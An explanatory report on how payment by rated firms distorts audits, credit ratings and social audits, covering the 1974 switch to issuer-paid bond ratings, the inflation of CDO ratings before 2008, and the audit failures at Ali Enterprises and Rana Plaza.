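# Paid ratings and audits of companies' safety and social practices, and how payment distorts them

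## How firms' conduct is rated and who pays for it

Companies make claims about their own conduct that few outsiders can check. A shopper cannot inspect the factory that made a shirt, and a bank that runs its customer service on an AI model cannot read the developer's security logs. Auditing firms, certifiers, rating companies, government inspectors and charities do the checking for them. This report calls any such organisation a rater, and the company it judges the rated firm.

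The rated firm very often pays the rater. Bond markets call this arrangement "issuer-pays" because the borrower who issues a bond pays the agency that grades it. The arrangement is practical because the firm holds the records, wants the certificate and has the money. But the rater then gets its income from companies it may have to fail, so it may fail fewer of them than it should. How serious this risk is depends on what kind of judgement the rater gives, how it reaches that judgement, and who besides the payer has a say in it.

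### Audits, certificates, scores and grades

People use the words "audit" and "certification" loosely. The nearest thing to an official vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international bodies that write technical standards. It defines an audit as a process in which the auditor gathers and objectively evaluates information to determine how far something meets requirements set beforehand. Certification is an outside body's statement that a firm has met the requirements, usually for a fixed term. ISO/IEC cautions that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. Certification often follows an audit, but an audit can also end in a list of faults and no certificate. A false pass is a rater's report that a firm meets a standard when the firm does not.

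A firm either has a certificate or lacks one, whereas a score places it on a scale, such as 0 to 100. A letter grade divides such a scale into bands. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, covers both opinions and scores if they are based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. Grades are easy to read but hide differences within a band. If an A starts at 80, a firm scoring 80 gets the same grade as one scoring 89 but a different grade from one scoring 79.

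Two audits of the same firm can also differ greatly in depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while the highest level requires enough investigation to rule out significant deception. Readers tend to assume that an audit was of the deeper kind. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing still has an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there was no fraud, although auditors claim much less than that.

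### From criteria to publication

Before a furniture factory can be certified for worker safety, a government, a trade association or the certifier itself must choose the criteria. These might include a limit on wood dust in the air, clear fire exits and training for anyone who uses a saw. The choice matters because if the criteria require a written dust policy but set no limit on dust, the factory can meet the dust requirement just by writing a policy.

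The next step is to gather evidence. The cheapest kind is self-report, a questionnaire that the factory's managers fill in. Documents such as training records and maintenance logs are harder to fake, though people do fake them. On a site visit the auditor can watch the saws running and talk to the workers, but managers who know the date can clean up beforehand. A test, in this case a measurement of dust at the bench, relies least on what people say. Auditors can rarely look at everything, so they sample, and it matters whether the auditor or the factory picks the workshops.

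The rater then has to combine the findings. Suppose the factory earns 90 for training and 40 for dust. With equal weights, its score is 65. With weights of 80% for training and 20% for dust, its score is 80, even though the factory is just as dusty. For this reason, the European Union wants separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and requires raters who publish a combined rating to disclose the weights.

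The next step is to decide whether the factory passes. If the pass mark is 70, it fails under the first set of weights and passes under the second. The result is then published, in anything from a full report to a logo on a website. After that, a certifier may keep checking and may suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC also allows the client to request withdrawal, so if a certificate disappears, that does not by itself prove that the firm failed.

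### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The rated firm is one of several possible payers. Investors or business customers may buy ratings to guide their own decisions. An insurer may pay because it will have to cover the losses if the rating is wrong. The state may pay from taxes or an industry levy, and donors may pay for ratings that anyone can read free. Organisations that assess AI developers currently get money from both philanthropy and the developers. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators would be better payers, but they don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

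Whoever pays for a rating or audit has interests of their own. A retailer with autumn orders at a furniture factory, for example, may want the factory to pass its audit nearly as much as the factory does.

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it and who controls publication, as well as on who pays. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes a system in which the law requires a firm to undergo an audit but lets the firm choose and pay the auditor. The danger is that the auditor may be lenient in order to be hired again. If the state refunded the fee but the firm still chose the auditor, the auditor would still have a client to lose. If the firm paid but a public agency assigned the auditor by lot, the firm would have no future business to offer or withhold.

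The benefit of having someone other than the firm choose and pay the auditor can be lost if the auditor has signed a contract that forbids disclosing its findings. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists such contracts as a risk in audits of AI systems.

Calling an auditor "independent" or "third-party" does not establish who selects or pays it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a New York City Council proposal to require an impartial evaluation of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor, which did not specify how that auditor would be selected or vetted. ISO/IEC reserves "third-party" for a body that is independent of the firm and has no interest as a user of its products, but adds that the label does not depend on who the parties to the contract are, so the rated firm may still pay a third-party auditor.

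### Five distortions

The simplest distortion is leniency, where a rater passes a firm it should fail, or raises its score, to keep it as a client. Another is rating shopping, where a firm seeks several judgements and buys or publishes only the most favourable. This can mislead the public even when every rater is honest. If three honest raters give a firm 62, 68 and 74, for example, the public may see only the 74.

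Two related problems can arise even when no one pays a fee. One is paper compliance, in which a firm has the documents a standard requires but doesn't follow the practices they describe. The other comes from letter grades, which encourage firms to aim their effort at a grade boundary. If an A starts at 80, a firm at 79 will work hard for one more point, while a firm at 72 has less reason to improve.

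A rater that needs a firm's permission to inspect it again next year may soften or withhold what it found this year, even if a charity pays all its bills. Brundage and colleagues see this pressure on the organisations that test AI models before release, since developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms.

Some false passes have duller causes. An auditor may simply lack the skill or the time to find the fault.

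### The price of a false pass

Suppose the furniture factory exceeds the dust limit and the auditor knows it. If the auditor refuses the pass, it loses the client, whose future business is worth F. If it grants the pass, it keeps the client, but with probability p somebody exposes the false pass, which costs the auditor L in damages, fines and lost customers. An auditor that cares only about money will grant the pass whenever F is greater than the expected cost, pL.

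If F is $200,000 and L is $10 million, a false pass at p = 1% costs the auditor $100,000 on average, so leniency leaves it $100,000 better off. At p = 3%, the average cost is $300,000, and leniency leaves the auditor $100,000 worse off. The auditor breaks even when p equals F/L, which is 2%.

One remedy is to raise p with backchecks, which are second, independent measurements that test whether the auditor reported truthfully. Suppose a regulator re-measures the dust in one certified factory in fifty, chosen at random, and always catches a false pass when it does. The auditor's chance of escaping both the regulator and the ordinary routes of exposure is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so p rises from 1% to about 3%. Another remedy is to remove F. If a third party assigns the auditor and ignores the factory's complaints when making the next assignment, a refusal costs the auditor nothing.

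| Arrangement | Cost of refusing a pass (F) | Chance of exposure (p) | Expected cost of a false pass (pL) | Cheaper for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses auditor, no backchecks | $200,000 | 1% | $100,000 | False pass |
| Factory chooses auditor, one factory in fifty backchecked | $200,000 | about 3% | about $300,000 | Refusal |
| Third party assigns auditor, no backchecks | $0 | 1% | $100,000 | Refusal |

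Both remedies can leak. People who trust an auditor tend to stop checking. In the model of *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder with more reason to verify the auditor's work does verify more, and the auditor responds with more effort; but a stakeholder who already expects a diligent auditor verifies less. A backcheck rate fixed by rule does not sag in this way. As for F, it can return by the side door if the auditor hopes to sell the factory advice. *Outsider Oversight* cites research in which auditors who might sell other services to their clients gave more favourable audits. The European Union forbids ESG raters to offer consulting from within the same legal entity, under a regulation that, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, applies from 2 July 2026. (ESMA is the EU's securities regulator, and supervises the raters.)

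The example also treats leniency as all-or-nothing, when in practice it comes in degrees. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models these degrees. A manager wants to report as high a number r as possible, and the auditor would prefer the number X. The auditor loses (r − X)² if it accepts the report, so small exaggerations hurt it little and large ones a lot. If it rejects the report, it loses a fixed (π<sup>R</sup>)², where π<sup>R</sup> plays the same role as F above. The auditor therefore does better to accept any report within π<sup>R</sup> of X, which means it tolerates more exaggeration when rejection would hurt it more. A manager who knew X could report X + π<sup>R</sup> and the auditor would still accept it.

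### The argument from reputation

Raters have a serious reply to all this. Clients pay for a certificate only if people believe it, and one scandal can discredit a rater's certificates for every client at once. On this view, L is enormous, and a sensible rater would not risk it for any single fee. The legal scholar John Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, describes auditors and similar professionals as "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their own reputations to vouch for others' information. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, made a similar case in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* He granted that large consulting fees might look like a conflict of interest, but held that partners would generally never approve something improper for the sake of one.

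Well-run firms have a reason to want strict raters. If anyone can claim to be safe, a careless firm can make the same claim as a careful one while spending less on safety. A rating that the careless firm cannot get is therefore worth paying for, and a strict rater should be able to charge more than a lax one. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, build a formal model of credit ratings in which reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium. Some distortion remains in their model because those who purchase ratings need not reveal them.

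Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model credit rating agencies and find that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation varies with fee income and with the chance that the rated securities default. A boom can change both in ways that weaken reputation's discipline.

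Concern for reputation can even make a rating less informative. *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008) shows that an agency with both public and private information about a project may ignore the private information.

The history of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen supports both sides. According to company lore retold in the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen’s Reputation in Shreds*, the founder made the firm's name in the 1930s by giving up the prized du Pont account rather than accept a generous definition of operating income. Seventy years later, Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after keeping huge debts off its books. Investigators looked into whether Andersen had helped set up the transactions involved, and Andersen said its accountants had been misled by Enron. According to Mises Daily's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*, the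 firm lost at least 143 of its 2,311 corporate clients and laid off about 7,000 of its 26,000 employees while it was still looking for a rescuer.

L was therefore as large as the reputation argument requires, yet the prospect of it did not keep Andersen out of trouble. This may be partly because an auditing firm does not decide as one person. The partner who looks after a client feels the loss of F directly but shares L with thousands of colleagues. The argument also depends on outsiders finding out reasonably often which raters are strict. Where lax raters are rarely exposed, their certificates look the same as those of strict raters, and a careful firm gains little by paying extra for a strict one.

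## Bond ratings paid for by the issuer

The bond market is useful for studying how raters behave when the firms they rate pay them, because defaults, or missed payments, eventually show which grades were too high. A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. A company that wants $50 million might issue twenty-year bonds, pay interest to whoever holds them and repay the $50 million at the end. Buyers want to know how likely the company is to default and how much they would get back if it did.

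A bond rating is a grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay the bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, for bonds already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letter grades into notches, so A+ is one notch above A. Moody's, the third large agency, uses slightly different symbols. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

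The agency's analysts study an ordinary company's accounts, its industry and the state of the economy, and a committee decides the grade. S&P and Fitch grade mainly on the probability of default, while Moody's grades on expected loss, which also depends on how much investors would recover. If a bond has a 2% chance of default and its holders would then lose 60% of their money, the expected loss is 1.2%. The agency keeps monitoring the bond after publishing the rating, and may raise or lower the grade.

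Ratings also have legal force. Many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and the amount of capital insurers must hold depends on the ratings of what they own (Becker and Milbourn 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that such rules could give ratings large effects on the market even if ratings conveyed no information about risk. This weakens the argument from reputation, because a borrower may still pay for an AAA rating that nobody believes if it lets a pension fund buy the bond.

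### From selling manuals to charging borrowers

John Moody published letter grades for railroad bonds in a book in 1909, and for the next six decades the rating agencies earned most of their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

A common explanation for the switch from charging subscribers to charging issuers is free-riding. Subscribers could pass a printed rating on to people who hadn't paid, and photocopiers made this much easier. An issuer can't free-ride in the same way, because it needs a rating of its own bond. Charging the issuer also lets the agency publish the rating for free, so small investors see the same grade as large ones.

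In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, created an official category of recognised rating agencies. Seven firms held the designation at some point before 2003, but mergers reduced them to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The agencies therefore had few rivals, and regulation guaranteed demand for their ratings.

The way rating agencies charged for complex deals sharpened their conflict of interest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010 draft) cites an SEC report which found that an agency typically got its fee only if it issued the rating. An issuer that disliked the proposed grade could go to another agency. The clients were also few and large, so an agency that annoyed one risked losing much more than a single fee. In a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), 12 arrangers accounted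 for 80% of the business.

### What happened when S&P changed its customers

Moody's and S&P switched four years apart, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only one charged the issuer. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period to measure the effect of the fee, comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of each corporate bond in a sample issued between 1971 and 1978. An improving economy in 1974 should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the difference between them about the same, so a change in the difference points to something that happened at S&P.

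Until July 1974, only Moody's charged issuers, and S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In a 2011 summary of the study, the three economists put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, roughly equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the interest rate on the average bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

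S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those of lower credit quality. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, while a general change in S&P's methods would not obviously do so.

However, the comparison cannot show which agency was right in 1973. Perhaps S&P had been too harsh, and dealing directly with issuers gave it better information. Bonsall takes roughly this view in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014). He finds that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that charged investors, and he reinterprets the higher ratings as more informative. Both findings can be true, because an agency might learn more about every issuer and still round up ratings for those that pay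 most. So the 1974 switch is good evidence that the fee changed ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them worse.

### What a third agency did to the first two

If issuers can press raters for better grades, more competition among raters should give issuers more bargaining power. Politicians and investors had often hoped that competition would instead improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test the effect of competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

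Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch grew most, ratings from Moody's and S&P moved closer to AAA and became a poorer guide to the yields at which bonds traded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

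Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so Fitch had not simply grown where default was harder to predict. Its share was also unrelated to industry profits or to demand for debt. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, and so gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations.

Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for industry effects. Becker and Milbourn had also allowed for fixed differences between industries, so the disagreement is about whether they removed enough of the industries' own influence. The effect of competition on corporate ratings is therefore less certain than the fall from 7.7 to 2.2 suggests.

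### How shopping inflates honest ratings

An issuer can get an inflated rating without corrupting anyone. Suppose three agencies honestly rate a bond that deserves an A. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings, it will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

This number follows from the average gap between any two agencies' errors, which is 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches. Three agencies form three pairs, and the distance from the lowest rating to the highest is always half the sum of the three gaps, so it averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69 notches. Since errors are equally likely in either direction, the highest rating is on average half that distance, or 0.85 notch, above the truth.

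The distortion grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree:

| Agencies asked | Error of a quarter notch | Error of one notch | Error of two notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

Each entry is the average number of notches by which the best rating is too high. An investor who knew the issuer had asked three agencies could subtract 0.85 notch and be right on average, but usually only the issuer and the agencies know how many were asked.

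Shopping distorts ratings less if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, though this doesn't make any agency more accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, for instance, three agencies with one-notch errors give an average distortion of 0.42 notch rather than 0.85.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), which they summarise for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp present a theory in which ratings inflation arises from disagreement among agencies. They wanted to explain why the great wave of inflated ratings came only in the 2000s, when issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. In their model every agency is honest. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, and the issuer does best to publish all the ratings, because the extra information reassures investors and raises the price. When an asset is complex, the ratings differ more,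 and above some threshold of complexity the issuer gains more by hiding the bad ones. Issuers may then prefer complex assets because they get more varied ratings to choose from.

Complexity also makes it easier for an issuer to pressure an agency. When several ratings are defensible, the analyst can choose the one the client wants without breaking any rule.

### Turning junk loans into AAA bonds

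The most important complex assets were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a shell company that buys a pool of loans or bonds, paying for it by selling its own bonds in layers, or tranches. Losses fall on the lower tranches first. If the pool is worth $100 million and the top tranche is $70 million, holders of the top tranche lose nothing until the pool has lost more than $30 million. The top tranche can therefore be much safer than the loans behind it.

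The size of the AAA tranche depends on the agency's estimate of how much the pool would lose in a scenario so bad it should almost never happen. Fitch's standard for a seven-year AAA tranche was a probability of 0.08%, so if the chance of the pool losing more than 30% was no higher than that, up to 70% of the deal could be AAA. The underwriter, the bank arranging the deal, must also show that the tranche would be paid on time under a range of interest rates and default patterns.

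Griffin and Tang (2009), in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, analyze a real pool of 210 assets from 91 borrowers, with an average rating of B+, four notches below investment grade. By their simulation, the pool's loss in the AAA scenario was 46.5%, so 53.5% of a pool of junk could become AAA bonds. This result depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together. Losses in a large pool are fairly predictable if borrowers default independently, but the AAA bonds may not be safe if one fall in house prices can ruin them all.

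Griffin and Tang studied how one of the three big agencies rated 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Their data included the agency's own model outputs, which a simple simulation reproduced quite closely, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the share that the agency actually rated AAA was only 0.49, so factors outside the model determined a good deal of the rating.

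Of these adjustments, 84% were upward, and they raised the AAA share of a deal by an average of 12.1 percentage points. For the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the fifth with the largest share, it made essentially no adjustment. Because the weakest deals received the largest increases, AAA tranches came out similar in size even when the pools behind them were quite different.

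Griffin and Tang found that neither manager experience nor insurance explained the adjustments. Either could have justified some of them, since the agencies had always said that a committee, not a model, decides the rating. The agencies also later downgraded the deals with larger adjustments more severely, which would be unlikely if the committee had spotted strengths the model missed.

The agency also departed from its published standard for AAA. In the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. With both departures combined, the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB bond.

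None of this proves that the fee was the cause, but a companion study comes closer. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about CDOs than the surveillance department, which monitored the deals afterwards. The agency was more likely to later downgrade CDOs for which the ratings division's assumptions had been more favourable. Since both departments belonged to the same agency, a lack of expertise or data cannot easily explain why the ratings division's assumptions were consistently more favourable.

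### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

By value, 84.1% of the rated CDO bonds in Griffin and Tang's sample were AAA, compared with 11.6% of ordinary corporate bonds over the same years. Many of the CDOs held securities backed by subprime mortgages. When American house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the losses reached tranches that investors had treated as almost risk-free.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products (bonds backed by pools of other debts) in November 2007. Five hundred tranches fell by more than ten notches, enough to take an AAA bond to junk status. More than 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis affected AAA securities. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the securities originally rated AAA in Griffin and Tang's sample had kept that rating, and 31.2% had fallen to CC, a few steps above default.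 Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) of asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities, did worst, with 78.6% of their AAA tranches downgraded.

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening, and that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. The SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous one, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", after complaining that her firm's model missed half of the deal's risk.

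Honest error explains part of the disaster. But Skreta and Veldkamp note that complexity alone should have produced errors in both directions. Honest error could have inflated nearly all the ratings at once only if the agencies shared a mistake. They probably did share one, which was underestimating how far mortgage defaults would move together. That mistake still does not explain why adjustments outside the model were upward five times as often as downward.

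It is harder to tell whether the main problem was shopping or leniency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. That fits shopping, since the issuer may have sought several ratings and kept only the best. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the only problem, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. They also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This looks like "catering", where an agency bends its own judgement to keep the issuer from going elsewhere.

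### Why booms make it worse

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model shopping and leniency together. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones default, with probability p. The agency gets a signal of the investment's type that is right with probability e. After a bad signal, the agency knows that the probability of default is e × p. It must then choose, like the furniture factory's auditor, between losing the fee and risking its reputation.

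Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time, and a default on a highly rated bond costs the agency $5 million in reputation. A false good rating then costs the agency 0.8 × 0.25 × $5 million, or $1 million on average. If the fee is $600,000, the agency does better by rating honestly. If a boom cuts the default rate of bad investments to 10%, the expected cost falls to $400,000, and the agency profits from the false rating. Booms may also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises how much an issuer can gain from an inflated rating.

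Competition can also do harm. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer two chances at a good rating. In the 2010 draft, Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency serves the market better than two over a broad range of conditions. When they add a second period to the model, so that the value of reputation depends on future business, a single agency is better in every case. This conclusion concerns how issuers use competing ratings and does not cover every other problem a monopoly can cause.

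### The case for letting issuers pay

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that the alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded, and those who must satisfy a capital rule may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) studied the corporate bond ratings of Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, and found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want the extra income without holding the extra capital that a lower rating would require. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure, because much of it comes from the rules that give ratings legal force.

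Free-riding also remains a problem for agencies that sell ratings to investors. They have to keep their ratings behind a paywall, and the more useful the ratings are, the more people will try to get them free. The agencies may end up with too little money to do careful work.

The strongest evidence in defence of issuer-paid ratings is that ordinary corporate ratings held up much better than CDO ratings, although issuers paid for both. In data from 1920 to 2008, about 88% of AAA corporate ratings were still AAA a year later. The CDO figure of 36.9% covers longer and varying periods, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is still large. A fee from the issuer is evidently not enough on its own to make a rating unreliable. The agencies had long default records, public accounts and many separate clients for corporate bonds, but for CDOs they had short records, private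 data and a few very large clients who could redesign the product until it passed.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think tank's comparison of payment models, concludes that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. As evidence, it notes that even in the mortgage and CDO markets of the crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the bonds correctly. If 10% of AAA tranches and 40% of BBB tranches default, the ranking is correct, but investors who bought the AAA tranches as nearly riskless still lose a lot of money. Capital rules depend on the level of risk behind each grade, so a correct ranking does little to make them work.

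### Remedies, and the turn to private ratings

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. It does not stop issuers from shopping for ratings, because they can still publish only the ones they like. To prevent that, the law would also have to require issuers to disclose every rating they commission. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into getting the rating right, so somebody may need to check its methods.

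Congress considered going further and taking the choice of rater away from the issuer. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to structured products. Under the version the Senate had passed, a board would choose the agency for each initial rating. The issuer would still pay, but an agency could not win more work by being generous to it. The SEC delivered its study in 2012 but never created the board, so the idea remains untested in bond markets. Economists have, however, tried randomly assigning auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

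By 2025 and 2026, concern had shifted to private ratings, which an agency gives to the borrower and the investors in a deal but does not publish. Life insurers hold many privately arranged loans, and their regulators use ratings to decide how much capital the insurers must hold against those loans. Suppose the rules require $1 of capital per $100 of A-rated loans and $4 per $100 of BB-rated loans. An insurer with $500 million of these loans would need $5 million of capital if they were rated A and $20 million if they were rated BB, so it would want the A rating as much as the borrower does.

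Rival agencies, journalists and other investors can compare a public rating with the borrower's accounts and with what happens later, but few people outside the deal can do this with a private rating. An inflated private rating may therefore go unnoticed until the loan fails. An insurer that holds loans to maturity may not learn of the problem for years, and the policyholders who depend on its capital never see the rating.

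## Social audits of clothing factories

A social audit is an inspection of working conditions, usually at a factory that supplies a brand or retailer in another country. Brands began to adopt codes of conduct for their suppliers in the late 1990s, after campaigners and journalists exposed sweatshops, and they hired auditing companies to check that suppliers followed the codes. A factory can mistreat its workers and still ship good shirts, so many false passes are never discovered, whereas a bond that was rated too highly may eventually default. Two of the best-known audit failures were discovered only after many workers had died.

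### What happens during a social audit

An audit starts from a list of rules, which may be a brand's own code that suppliers must accept to get orders, or a shared standard such as SA8000, from the non-profit Social Accountability International, under which factories can earn a certificate. The code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a European platform of companies, covers wages, child labour, forced labour, and health and safety, and limits the working week to 48 hours plus some overtime.

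*More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a legal organisation that has brought complaints against auditors, describes how a BSCI audit proceeds. The factory's managers first fill in a questionnaire. The auditors then visit the factory, where they hold an opening meeting, look round, interview managers and workers, and read the files. After a closing meeting they write a report with photographs, and the results go into a database that other BSCI members can consult. The factory has to correct any faults the auditors found, and the corrections are checked on a further visit. The results stay valid for three years.

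In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied the records of an unnamed company that is one of the world's largest social auditors. Its audit teams averaged fewer than two people, and only 22% of the audits were unannounced. Factories had several weeks' notice of the rest.

A brand may commission and pay for an audit itself, or it may require one and have the factory, or an agent who arranges the factory's orders, pay for it. Factories or agents paid for 56% of the audits for which the auditing company's records named the payer. A factory may also seek a certificate on its own initiative to win customers, in which case it chooses and pays the certifier.

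### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000.

RINA could not easily blame the scope of the audit, because SA8000 covers fire safety. Short and colleagues call the locked exits and barred windows clear violations of the standard. The auditors may not have seen every hazard the workers faced, since managers can unlock a door on the morning of an inspection, but bars on windows are harder to hide.

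On the sixth anniversary of the fire, an association of survivors and bereaved families and several Pakistani and European labour organisations complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point. National Contact Points are government offices that handle complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They can mediate and make recommendations but cannot order anyone to pay damages.

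According to *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* by the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the complainants, RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits. The Italian National Contact Point's final statement, in *Italy* (2020), recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture, without implying liability, and match its checks to the dangers of countries and industries like Pakistan's textile sector. A trade union confederation also wanted the conciliator's report published, but it stayed private because RINA did not agree. The Clean Clothes Campaign later said its attempts to raise the matter with RINA from March 2021 were fruitless.

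One company, the German clothing brand KiK, did pay the victims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clean Clothes Campaign writes open letter to RINA*. Shoppers know a clothing brand's name and can boycott it, but few have heard of the firm that certified the factory.

### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,130 people and injuring more than 2,500. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, puts the deaths at 1,138. At least two auditing companies had inspected factories in the building.

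Bureau Veritas audited a manufacturer called New Wave for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, in 2011 and 2012. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) reports that Loblaw could have ordered an audit that covered the building's structure but chose a "basic audit", which did not. Even so, the auditors noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of floors that jutted out over the original building. They also recorded 30 violations of Loblaw's code, some of them "major non-compliance". One was that New Wave had failed or refused to produce its business licence. Loblaw did not follow up on any of these violations.

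It is hard to call this a false pass, because the auditors reported many problems, including a missing licence and a floor being added on top of the factory, and their client did nothing about them. The narrow scope still mattered, because no engineer was there to assess what an extra storey might do to the building. The danger was also known from earlier collapses, which killed 65 workers at a sweater factory in 2005 and 22 people in another multi-storey building in Dhaka a year later.

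TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited Phantom Apparel, another factory in the building, in June 2012. A BSCI member had commissioned the audit. ECCHR alleges that the auditors missed child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women. It also asks why their report described the building's construction quality as good if they had not been asked to assess it.

TÜV Rheinland replied in *Bangladesh* (2018) that it had audited one floor for labour conditions, that construction defects lay outside the audit, and that social auditors have no expertise in structural analysis. This is a fair answer to the charge that its auditors should have foreseen the collapse, but a poor one to ECCHR's question about the report, because auditors who lack the expertise to assess a building should not describe it as good.

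Neither dispute ended with a finding of liability against an auditor. ECCHR and others filed a complaint against TÜV Rheinland with the German National Contact Point in May 2016. Mediation failed after two years because, according to the OECD summary of the case, the two sides' approaches to social audits were too far apart. TÜV Rheinland says the office's final statement exonerated it, having found no sign that the audit contributed to the collapse. That finding does not settle the allegations about child labour and overtime, which a social audit is supposed to examine. The office also recommended that the industry discuss whether to publish audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for audits.

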